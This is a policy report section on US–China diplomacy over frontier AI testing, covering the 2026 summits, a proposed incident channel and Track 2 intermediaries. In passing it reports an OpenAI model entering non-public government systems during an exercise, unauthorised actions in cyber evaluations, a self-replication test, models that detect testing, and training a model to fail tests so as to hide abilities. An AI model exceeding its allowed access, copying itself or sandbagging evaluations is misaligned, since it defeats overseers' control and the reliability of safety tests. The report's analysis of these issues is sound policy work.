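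*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a review on the Sandia National Laboratories website, called the results modest. The best-known result was the two leaders' November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its policy conditional on the other's, so the two governments had to negotiate only the timing and context of the announcement. That approach works for a principle both sides already hold, but it would be much harder to use for a test threshold, because each side would want to know how the other measured its models.

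The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president in January 2025.

### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The announcement included no agenda. Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching statement.

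Most of the detail about the talks came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said they would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. He also said they could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

Around the time of the Beijing summit, Chinese scholars made several proposals for such talks, which Concordia AI's newsletter summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation, talks on terminology and joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange evaluation methods and red-teaming techniques. Cai also warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments that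 the United States had defined alone. These scholars do not speak for the government, but their proposals are close to those of American analysts such as Singer, who wants testing to be the first item on the agenda.

The first dialogue took place in the United States in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported the commerce ministry's announcement, which gave no details of the discussion. Bessent had been expected to lead the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese trade delegation. Before the talks, the analyst Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Neither side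 has announced such a definition.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for "SI incidents". China's version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is nearly the same but uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Researchers usually reserve the term for a future AI that greatly surpasses people, so a technical annex should define the models it covers rather than rely on either label.

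Neither announcement mentions testing. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. This is the clearest official support so far for a US–China exchange on test methods. However, it was an American expectation, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no such item in China's public summary of the agreement.

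### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they had discussed AI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". Without a definition, testers have nothing to measure. The headline calls this an agreement, but the article supports it only with Trump's account. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that tried to control or suppress the technology.

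Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting quotes Xi calling for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. That plan could include work on testing, but nothing announced so far commits them to it.

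The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, this agreement does not require a capability test. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

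The September agreement promised another exchange in November. The Korea Times took this to mean the Shenzhen summit, so the leaders' conversation there may have been that exchange. There is no public sign of a separate meeting of experts in late November or early December, or of any outcome on testing. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

| Point | American account | Chinese account | Status |
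|---|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Announced in September | Announced in September | Agreed |
| A channel for incidents | Announced in September | Announced in September | Agreed, without a published trigger |
| The name "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Xinhua uses "AI" | American account only |
| The next exchange | By November | In November | Agreed, but the form was unclear |
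| Exchanging practices for pre-release testing | Bessent expected it | Absent from the September summary | American expectation |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump said both leaders supported them | Xi called for preventing AI risks | Shared concern, no defined measure |
| People involved in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed | Xi called for human control of AI generally | Overlapping statements |

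The items in the table's first two rows are a basis for further work because both governments published them. An official who told a Chinese laboratory that Beijing has already agreed to exchange testing practices would be overstating the evidence.

### What would trigger an alert?

The incident channel has no published definition of an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. This narrows what counts as an incident but leaves each government to decide what threatens its security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen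 after an alert.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to American servers before anyone in Washington knew about it, and reasonably suspect an attack by the US government.

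To prevent that mistake, the developer would have to recognise the problem and tell American officials, who would have to decide quickly whether to warn Beijing. The Chinese official who received the warning would then have to reach the people defending the network. A useful first message could be short:

- when the incident began and which systems it affected;
- whether a person had directed the model to enter them;
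- whether the model was still running;
- how to block it;
- whom to contact for more information.

None of this requires the sender to reveal the model's weights or explain how to repeat the attack, but the receiver still has to believe that the intrusion was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. According to EconoTimes, he warned that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Testing the channel with invented incidents would let officials find misunderstandings before an emergency. The joint or parallel exercises Xiao proposes would suit this purpose.

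A low trigger for alerts would produce too many of them. If each of the 19 unauthorised actions in the British institute's cyber evaluations had prompted an alert to Beijing, officials there might soon have stopped treating alerts as urgent. But if alerts required proven damage, they would come too late to stop an agent that was still spreading. A workable rule would be to send an alert when a model enters a system in the other country without permission, or when its developer cannot stop it and it could reach such a system.

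That rule would still leave out most test results. If a laboratory finds in an isolated network that a model can carry out a complete attack, most people would not call that an incident. Yet the finding could be urgent if the model's weights are already public. The two governments could add a second trigger for a severe result on a released open-weight model, but they would first need to agree on the test and its threshold. They could handle less urgent results through the regular dialogue.

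Governments may also avoid sending alerts because doing so is embarrassing and can reveal a weakness to a rival. A precise trigger makes silence harder to justify, though neither side could easily force the other to use the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. They will need to decide which channel to use when an AI incident affects a military network, because two conflicting messages could be worse than a single late message.

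### Who should attend

The Geneva talks are a good reason for both sides to decide who will attend before they set the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to send senior officials together with technical experts, which would help to combine expertise with the authority to make decisions.

Asia Society lists five functions that a government needs for these talks:

- technical evaluation;
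- review of national security risks;
- judgement about the effects on industry;
- diplomatic coordination;
- political approval.

In the United States, Bessent has the president's confidence, but he has only a small staff and the Treasury has little experience with frontier models. The testers work at a different institution, CAISI, whose position has been unsettled. Asia Society reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director in April 2026, after four days, because of his earlier work for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily, but it published results again in July.

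Another group of experts, at the Energy Department and its nuclear security agency, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society suggests that CBRN weapons may be the easiest early subject for a technical exchange because neither government wants others to acquire them. This is a sensible topic, but secrecy law would prevent the American officials who know most about nuclear tests from telling their Chinese counterparts much. Methods for reporting biological tests would be easier to discuss.

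Authority in China is similarly divided. The foreign ministry can speak for the country but depends on outside experts to assess frontier models. The commerce ministry has more power through trade and export controls, but higher-ranking bodies can overrule it in sensitive cases. Neither ministry can direct the security agencies or the industry ministry. CnAISDA could help identify testers, although some choices would be awkward because the United States has put one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List.

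Before a meeting, each government could name one person with authority to approve an exchange and one who runs tests. Both should keep these roles between rounds of talks. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior leaders, to the first meeting on AI. Someone of that rank would give the talks political weight but could also make them too formal for testers to admit uncertainty. Holding a short political session followed by a longer technical one would reduce this problem.

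The testers should limit what they discuss. Singer would share ways to organise red teams, but not the prompts used to extract sensitive information from models or the specialist biological knowledge that developers add to them. He also wants the US government to consult frontier developers so that officials do not accidentally reveal trade secrets. Developers know the models best, but they benefit from tests that favour their products, so they should advise the delegation without choosing its agenda.

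### Keeping testing separate from chips

Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety measures. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that chips do not belong in the talks. They would also leave out China's access to American models and any pressure on China to give up open-weight releases, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its companies.

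In practice, AI talks are only weakly separated from trade talks. The September dialogue took place within the trade talks, whose lead officials also handle tariffs and technology restrictions. This helps in that the trade negotiators meet often and can reach their leaders. But a dispute over chips could delay an AI meeting because the same people handle both.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi still discussed AI, so new chip controls do not automatically end talks on the subject. It is less clear whether the controls delayed the technical work, because neither side has explained why no separate round of talks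 took place.

The safest arrangement would keep the trade officials as sponsors and give the testers their own meeting schedule. A working group that meets every two months to compare test protocols could continue through a tariff dispute unless a leader expressly stopped it. MacCarthy and Schonander's idea of "parallel" action, which they credit to the analyst Matt Sheehan, would also help. Each country would adopt a good testing practice because it was useful at home, without waiting for the other to make a concession. This is enough for methods and reporting rules, but accepting each other's results would require mutual commitments.

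### The summits and the institutes' network

China has taken part in the international AI safety summits since the first one, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. A vice minister of science and technology led its delegation, and China signed the final declaration. The signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The declaration gave China and Western governments some common language for discussing severe risks, but it did not require any of them to run a particular test.

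China also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but it was not among the countries that agreed to develop a network of AI safety institutes. That November, the network held its first meeting in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

DigiChina could not establish why China was absent. Beijing may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared that they would announce an institute and then be refused entry. Individual Chinese experts did attend some of the San Francisco meetings. Three months later, China presented CnAISDA as its counterpart institute, which removed one practical obstacle but did not make China a member.

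The network is the only forum in this section centred on evaluation. Its members develop methods together and run the same tests. China's absence matters because its testers missed the disputes over translation and grading from which the other institutes learned how to improve the method. If Chinese experts receive only the finished protocol, they will have to discover many of the same problems themselves.

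Full membership is probably too ambitious a first step. The United States would have to accept a Chinese organisation in a technical group with its allies, and CnAISDA would have to decide which of its members could speak for it. As a smaller step, CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory could repeat one of the network's published tests on the same open-weight models. The network's institutes could then compare the Chinese results with their own at a single meeting. Nobody would have to share private test questions or decide whether China should join.

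Bringing both countries to the same event does not ensure cooperation. Asia Society found that American officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety experts at international events that both attended.

### The scientific reports and the UN

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. It reviews published research on what advanced AI can do, the risks it creates and how to manage them, so it is useful for agreeing on vocabulary and finding where the evidence is weak. It does not test models or set rules. Chinese policy experts read it. In May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent state-linked think tank, cited the report when arguing that managing AI risks had become a global issue.

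The report can show governments that two evaluations disagree and explain why, but it cannot require either laboratory to release its data. It can also cover results only after they become public. The report could compare Chinese and Western findings much more reliably if testing bodies published their protocols and limits in a common format.

The UN has a similar scientific body and a separate forum for governments. In August 2025, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy. The General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military uses of AI, and neither has a mandate to test models or certify them as safe.

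A UN process would give countries that use Chinese and American models a say, even if they cannot build such models. Cai argues that global AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. But a meeting open to every member state is a poor place to discuss how to get dangerous biological advice out of a model. The meeting could endorse general rules for reporting tests and leave sensitive methods to a smaller group.

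China and the United States disagree about how much authority the UN should have. On 28 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, alongside continued dialogue with the US, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance". Stan also reported that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the Miami summit is unlikely to produce a multilateral testing agreement.

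This disagreement is more about authority than measurement. Washington could accept a voluntary method for recording the number of test attempts while rejecting a UN body that decides which models companies may release. A proposal that separates measurement from authority is more likely to succeed than one that presents a shared test as the first step towards global regulation.

### China's proposed organisation

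China also wants to create a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025. Chinese officials have presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI and coordinate rules and technical standards. Its work could include test methods, but China does not appear to have given the organisation a defined role in running evaluations or recognising their results.

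Its main advantage would be access to Chinese institutions that are absent from Western-led groups. It could also offer many developing countries both safety advice and help in using AI. The main disadvantage for a shared baseline is that the United States is unlikely to accept test results from a body it sees as an instrument of Chinese influence. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping the bilateral talks separate from both this proposal and an idea discussed at the G7 for an American-led coalition on AI rules.

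If the organisation does take up testing, its rules should require it to publish its protocols, disclose who pays for each evaluation and let laboratories in other countries repeat the public parts, so that outsiders can judge the work on its merits. Western testers could then use a sound result from Shanghai even if their governments had not joined the organisation.

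## Working through intermediary organizations

Officials who meet a few times a year have little time to read each other's policy documents or find out why two test results differ. A handful of non-governmental organisations do much of this work, as does the government of Singapore. They have five main jobs:

- translating and explaining documents, as Concordia AI does in its English newsletter;
- testing models from both countries with one method, as Concordia AI does on its monitoring platform;
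- hosting closed meetings, where people can try out an idea without committing a government to it;
- drafting shared research priorities;
- carrying findings between competing developers.

The last job is the least developed. The best recent example is a companion to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The companion collects leading developers' methods for managing AI agents and sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

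Most of the closed meetings are Track 2, meaning participants do not represent their governments. Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. They are easier to arrange than official talks, but *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, lists unintended disclosure of capabilities among their risks. Export law also applies to what an American laboratory sends to an intermediary in Beijing.

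### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, a former investment banker, founded Concordia AI as a social enterprise in Beijing. He is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a Western research group, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference. Kwan Yee Ng, also on Concordia's staff, has managed its work with the UN, the AI summits and Track 2 dialogues, and has written for the International AI Safety Report, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

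Foreign readers know Concordia AI mainly for its analysis in English. It published a brief on version 3.0 of TC260's framework on 23 September 2026, nine days after that version came out and on the day Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began. It also publishes an annual report on AI safety in China.

Concordia AI's influence is easier to trace inside China. It wrote a risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the lab's testers then checked 18 models against the framework's red lines and early warnings. Concordia AI also wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai and tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

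These close relationships are also Concordia AI's main weakness. It took a fee from DeepSeek and scores DeepSeek's models on its public platform. It belongs to the TC260 working group that drafts safety standards, and it also explains those standards to foreigners. None of this makes its results wrong, but readers have good reason to ask who pays for the rest of its work, and a public list of its funders is hard to find.

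### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an announcement from the research organisation FAR.AI, the meeting aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks and inform talks between governments.

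The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, began as a FAR.AI project and is now an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues.

IDAIS is best known for its joint statements on red lines and does not test models. But the Safe AI Forum also works on how Chinese and Western institutions could align their tests or recognise each other's. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* describes research projects for fellows, including comparisons of risk thresholds, methods, benchmark design and reporting formats.

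According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference when making policies and regulations. Zhang did not name any of those policies. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Cold War scientists' conferences that contributed to arms treaties and won a Nobel Peace Prize, though so far the comparison describes what IDAIS hopes to achieve.

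There is better evidence that IDAIS influenced a test. The Fudan team presented its self-replication result as the crossing of a red line. But the researchers may have had other reasons to test this ability, so the IDAIS statement may have influenced how they described the result more than their decision to run the experiment.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua and Carnegie dialogues

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led it at first, the South China Morning Post reported. By June 2026 it had met 14 times, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial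 Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders and says the teams meet in neutral countries. Brookings (2025) adds that each side has sent a consistent team, which makes it easier to return to earlier disagreements.

The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so each side wrote its own glossary. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Separate definitions are useful because they show differences that a negotiated text might hide.

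The American version, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines loss of control as a situation where people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, which is close to what Western testers mean by the term. Its definition of catastrophic risk is much more demanding. An event must permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population (more than 65 million people in the United States) or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would exceed the threshold in California's frontier AI law but fall far short of this one. Negotiators who agreed to test for "catastrophic" abilities would still need to specify which definition they meant.

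The dialogue began with military AI, and its glossary still reflects that focus. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, writes that Track 2 talks between the two countries now also cover loss of control, cyber threats and biological risks. The dialogue has not published a test method.

The Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, works more directly on frontier AI. Singer (2026), who co-directs its China AI Initiative, convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Sheehan (2026), the other co-director, argued for "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

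At a Brookings event in October 2026, Carnegie's Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate loss-of-control risks, test models that can tell they are being tested and build sandboxes that can contain them, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Two laboratories could work on these subjects without exchanging test scores. But Carnegie's staff study policy rather than run tests, so they would need a laboratory on each side to do the work.

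### Singapore and the 2026 consensus

Singapore belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which was founded without China. It took part in the network's meeting in Vancouver, according to Australia's Department of Industry. Chinese testers attend the annual scientific exchange that Singapore hosts, which produces the Singapore Consensus. Singapore's institute can therefore compare methods with both the network's members and Chinese testers, although it has no authority over Chinese or American developers.

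The exchange met on 18 and 19 May 2026. The organisers based a draft on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, and revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussion. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority shared the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. Of the 14 members of the steering committee, five work at Chinese institutions, three in Singapore, and six in North America. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, works for Concordia AI.

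| | China | West |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and regulators | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory | UK AISI, EU AI Office |
| Developers | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Universities | Fudan, Tsinghua, Zhejiang | Berkeley, Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford |
| Absent from the list | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | CAISI, xAI |

Everyone listed contributed as an individual, so CAICT's presence does not mean that CAICT or its ministry endorses the text. The absence of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also matters because they develop some of China's most capable models, which CAISI tests.

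On evaluation, the contributors agreed that laboratory results often predict real-world behaviour poorly. Their recommendations for future research include:

- harder cyber tests that keep pace with new models;
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with a group that does not have it;
- tests that give a model fewer clues that it is being evaluated;
- safety benchmarks that work in many languages;
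- red lines for loss of control that are clear enough to test.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that better tests for dangerous abilities may be critical within several months, but it contains no thresholds or test protocols. Negotiators can use it mainly as evidence that people at the main Chinese and Western testing bodies recognise the same unsolved problems.

### The Shanghai workshop

Two months later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed evening workshop during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on frontier model evaluation, standards and cooperation. Three Tsinghua institutes and one outside the university co-hosted it. Four days later, one of the co-hosts, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, published an account titled *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

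More than 70 people took part in the workshop. They came from universities, think tanks, companies, and the conference delegations of Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and other countries. Science officials from foreign embassies in China also attended, so the workshop was not purely Track 2. The account does not name the foreign participants.

Andrew Yao opened the meeting with the Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. He named three categories of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". The first two have close matches in Western frameworks, but the third probably does not. Yao also argued that open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations would build trust. Three more presentations followed:

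- Xue Lan of Tsinghua on assessing countries' AI capabilities;
- Xu Wei of Tsinghua on safety benchmarks;
- Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory on a "safety capability maturity model".

Maturity models usually grade how well an organisation manages something, so Xu Jia's subject may have had little to do with what an AI model can do.

The open discussion covered evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards, and the role of AI safety institutes. The hosts reported no agreement, joint statement or plan for a shared test, so the reported conclusions are Yao's own views and CnAISDA's promise to keep working on evaluation, standards and dialogue.

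In July 2025, the same conference had already released an action plan calling for shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing, but Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying it out. A year later, Chinese and foreign experts were still discussing how to begin mutual recognition.

### Judging an intermediary

A government or laboratory considering an intermediary can ask whether the organization is independent of the people whose models or policies it describes, whether it can run a test or find the flaws in one, whether it can reach people who make decisions, and whether its work has changed a particular test, framework or policy.

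| Intermediary | Independence | Technical skill | Access | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Mixed; works with developers it tests | High | Chinese laboratories and standards writers | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests; Z.ai's framework |
| IDAIS | Fairly high; foundation funding | High, but runs no tests | Leading scientists and some senior officials | Possibly the Fudan test; effect on policy only asserted |
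| Carnegie | Fairly high; American think tank | More policy than testing | Policy experts in both countries | None shown on a test |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Mixed; former officials have led it | Stronger on military AI than testing | High | Two glossaries; no policy shown |
| Singapore | A third government | High | Testers on both sides | Joint tests and a draft ISO standard |
| CnAISDA | Low; has state backing | High among its members | High in China | None shown on a test |

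The hardest question to answer is whether an intermediary's work had an effect. Tracing an effect requires finding a text or test that changed after the work, and then a citation, similar wording or an insider's account that connects the two. The link between Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests is strong because the laboratory applied a framework that Concordia AI had helped to write.

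A weaker case is the workshop on early warning and crisis coordination that Concordia AI, Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held in Shanghai in July 2025. Fourteen months later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The workshop may have helped, but the timing is also consistent with officials never having heard of it. The workshop's rules barred participants from revealing who said what, which encourages frankness but makes influence hard to trace.

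Meetings with powerful people do not prove influence either. That week, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on China's Politburo. The official summary does not specify which AI risks they discussed.

The best-documented effect on an institution is the creation of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews to show how Chinese experts adopted the idea of a safety institute from abroad. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised it, and CnAISDA launched eight months later. But Singer and colleagues judge that the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions.

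### Objections

The most common objection is that Chinese participants speak for the state. In April 2026, Xue Lan and another CnAISDA expert, Zeng Yi, joined a panel on AI risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held in the US Capitol. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) called the event the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. It noted that Xue advises China's State Council and that both men often appear in state media.

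Those ties are real, and an American audience should know about them. In July 2025, a Chinese planning official publicly confirmed that CnAISDA's founders had government support. But the Bitcoin Policy Institute lobbies for American leadership in computing, and its evidence about the men's positions and media appearances does not show that either of them distorted a test result.

A Chinese group without official connections would be freer to criticise but less able to bring a testing body to a meeting. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the October event that AI talks need a "green light from the top" in Beijing. It makes sense to use CnAISDA to arrange a meeting and to rely on repeated tests to decide whether its members' results are sound. Dong, who works at CISS, makes a similar case from the Chinese side, arguing that Cold War arms control relied on satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections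 instead of waiting for trust, and that tests third parties can repeat could play the same role for AI.

Funding can raise doubts about intermediaries on both sides. A Chinese official could object that Western foundations pay for IDAIS, just as an American official could worry about Concordia AI's clients. The terms of the DeepSeek assessment partly address such doubts because they set a fixed fee and give the developer no veto. Intermediaries could go further by naming their funders and listing any developer that paid them in the past year.

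The objection about selective access is harder to answer. All four speakers named in the account of the Shanghai workshop had also contributed to the Singapore Consensus. A small, stable group can speak frankly, but its members may already agree with each other more than their governments or companies do. Dong complains that American developers are selective too, deciding who may use the most advanced models more by geopolitical camp than by safety record. The organisers of the next exchange in Singapore could start by inviting test staff from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and CAISI.

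## Judging whether engagement serves Western security

A Western government can already test any Chinese model whose weights are public, without asking Beijing. Talking to Chinese testers is worthwhile only if it adds to what the government can do alone, for example by providing a timely warning or helping a Chinese developer catch a dangerous model before release. The government also has to consider what a rival might learn from the talks and what Beijing might want in return.

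Almost all published arguments are about the United States. Britain and the European Union have less of a lead over Chinese developers to protect, so they would lose less if a general test method leaked. But Britain's institute tests American companies' models, and those companies might stop cooperating if they thought its findings were reaching Beijing.

### The case for engagement

Singer argues that people can misuse a model to cause a catastrophe far from where it was built, and that neither government can contain that risk alone. The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks*, a podcast with Mark MacCarthy, adds the dangers of unintended escalation and of losing human control over critical decisions, neither of which requires a criminal. Some critics of broad talks accept part of this. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National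 Security Council, favours a narrow dialogue backed by heavy pressure, but he agrees in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a terrorist's AI-designed biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries.

Beijing may not feel the same urgency. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie offered a "half-baked" theory that China worries less about AI-assisted weapons because it feels less threatened by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House director for China, rejected this. He considers the Communist Party unusually preoccupied with worst cases and thinks it doubts how much AI adds to existing dangers. A convincing biology test could change minds in Beijing if Gewirtz is right, but it would have much less effect if Sheehan is.

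**Talks reveal what China can do.** Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue "self-preservation from a national security standpoint" at an Asia Society event in July 2026, because it lets Americans see where Chinese AI is heading and where it has failed (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also wants more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

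Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who reads that remark has a good reason to send diplomats with prepared statements instead of testers. The Americans would also reveal information to China.

Sheehan makes a less adversarial version of the argument. He does not expect either side to trust the other's promises, but thinks a serious conversation usually reveals whether people have thought hard about a risk. An American tester would notice if a Chinese counterpart claimed to measure deception but could not explain how to handle a model that recognises when it is being tested. This is useful evidence of the counterpart's competence, but weak evidence of whether the Chinese government would stop a release.

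**Better Chinese testing makes everyone safer.** Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies' tests for frontier risks were far behind American companies' tests, and that the United States should want to improve them. In his Carnegie article, he suggests a rule for choosing what to share: if a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it.

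The rule leaves out how people respond to a safer product. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that "seatbelts and brakes" can help a driver go faster. Suppose a technique reduces a model's failures per task by 25%, and Chinese organisations then trust the model with a third more tasks. Total failures stay the same (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). RAND particularly fears that China's armed forces would adopt systems that were slightly safer but still unreliable.

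This objection is much stronger against techniques that make a model more dependable than against tests that developers use to decide whether to delay a release. For example, showing a Chinese laboratory how to study rigorously whether a model helps novices grow a virus would do little to make that model more useful to an army.

### The case for narrow limits

RAND points out that a developer could use a hacking test to train the ability it measures. The test contains tasks and an automatic way to score success, which are also the main ingredients of reinforcement learning. A developer who knows exactly what a test measures could also train a model to fail it and so hide the ability.

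*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies further risks. Joint safety research could make every country's models more capable or help one rival more than the other. It could also expose national security information, especially in CBRN tests, and a hostile partner could plant a back door in shared software. The paper still concludes that verification research and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

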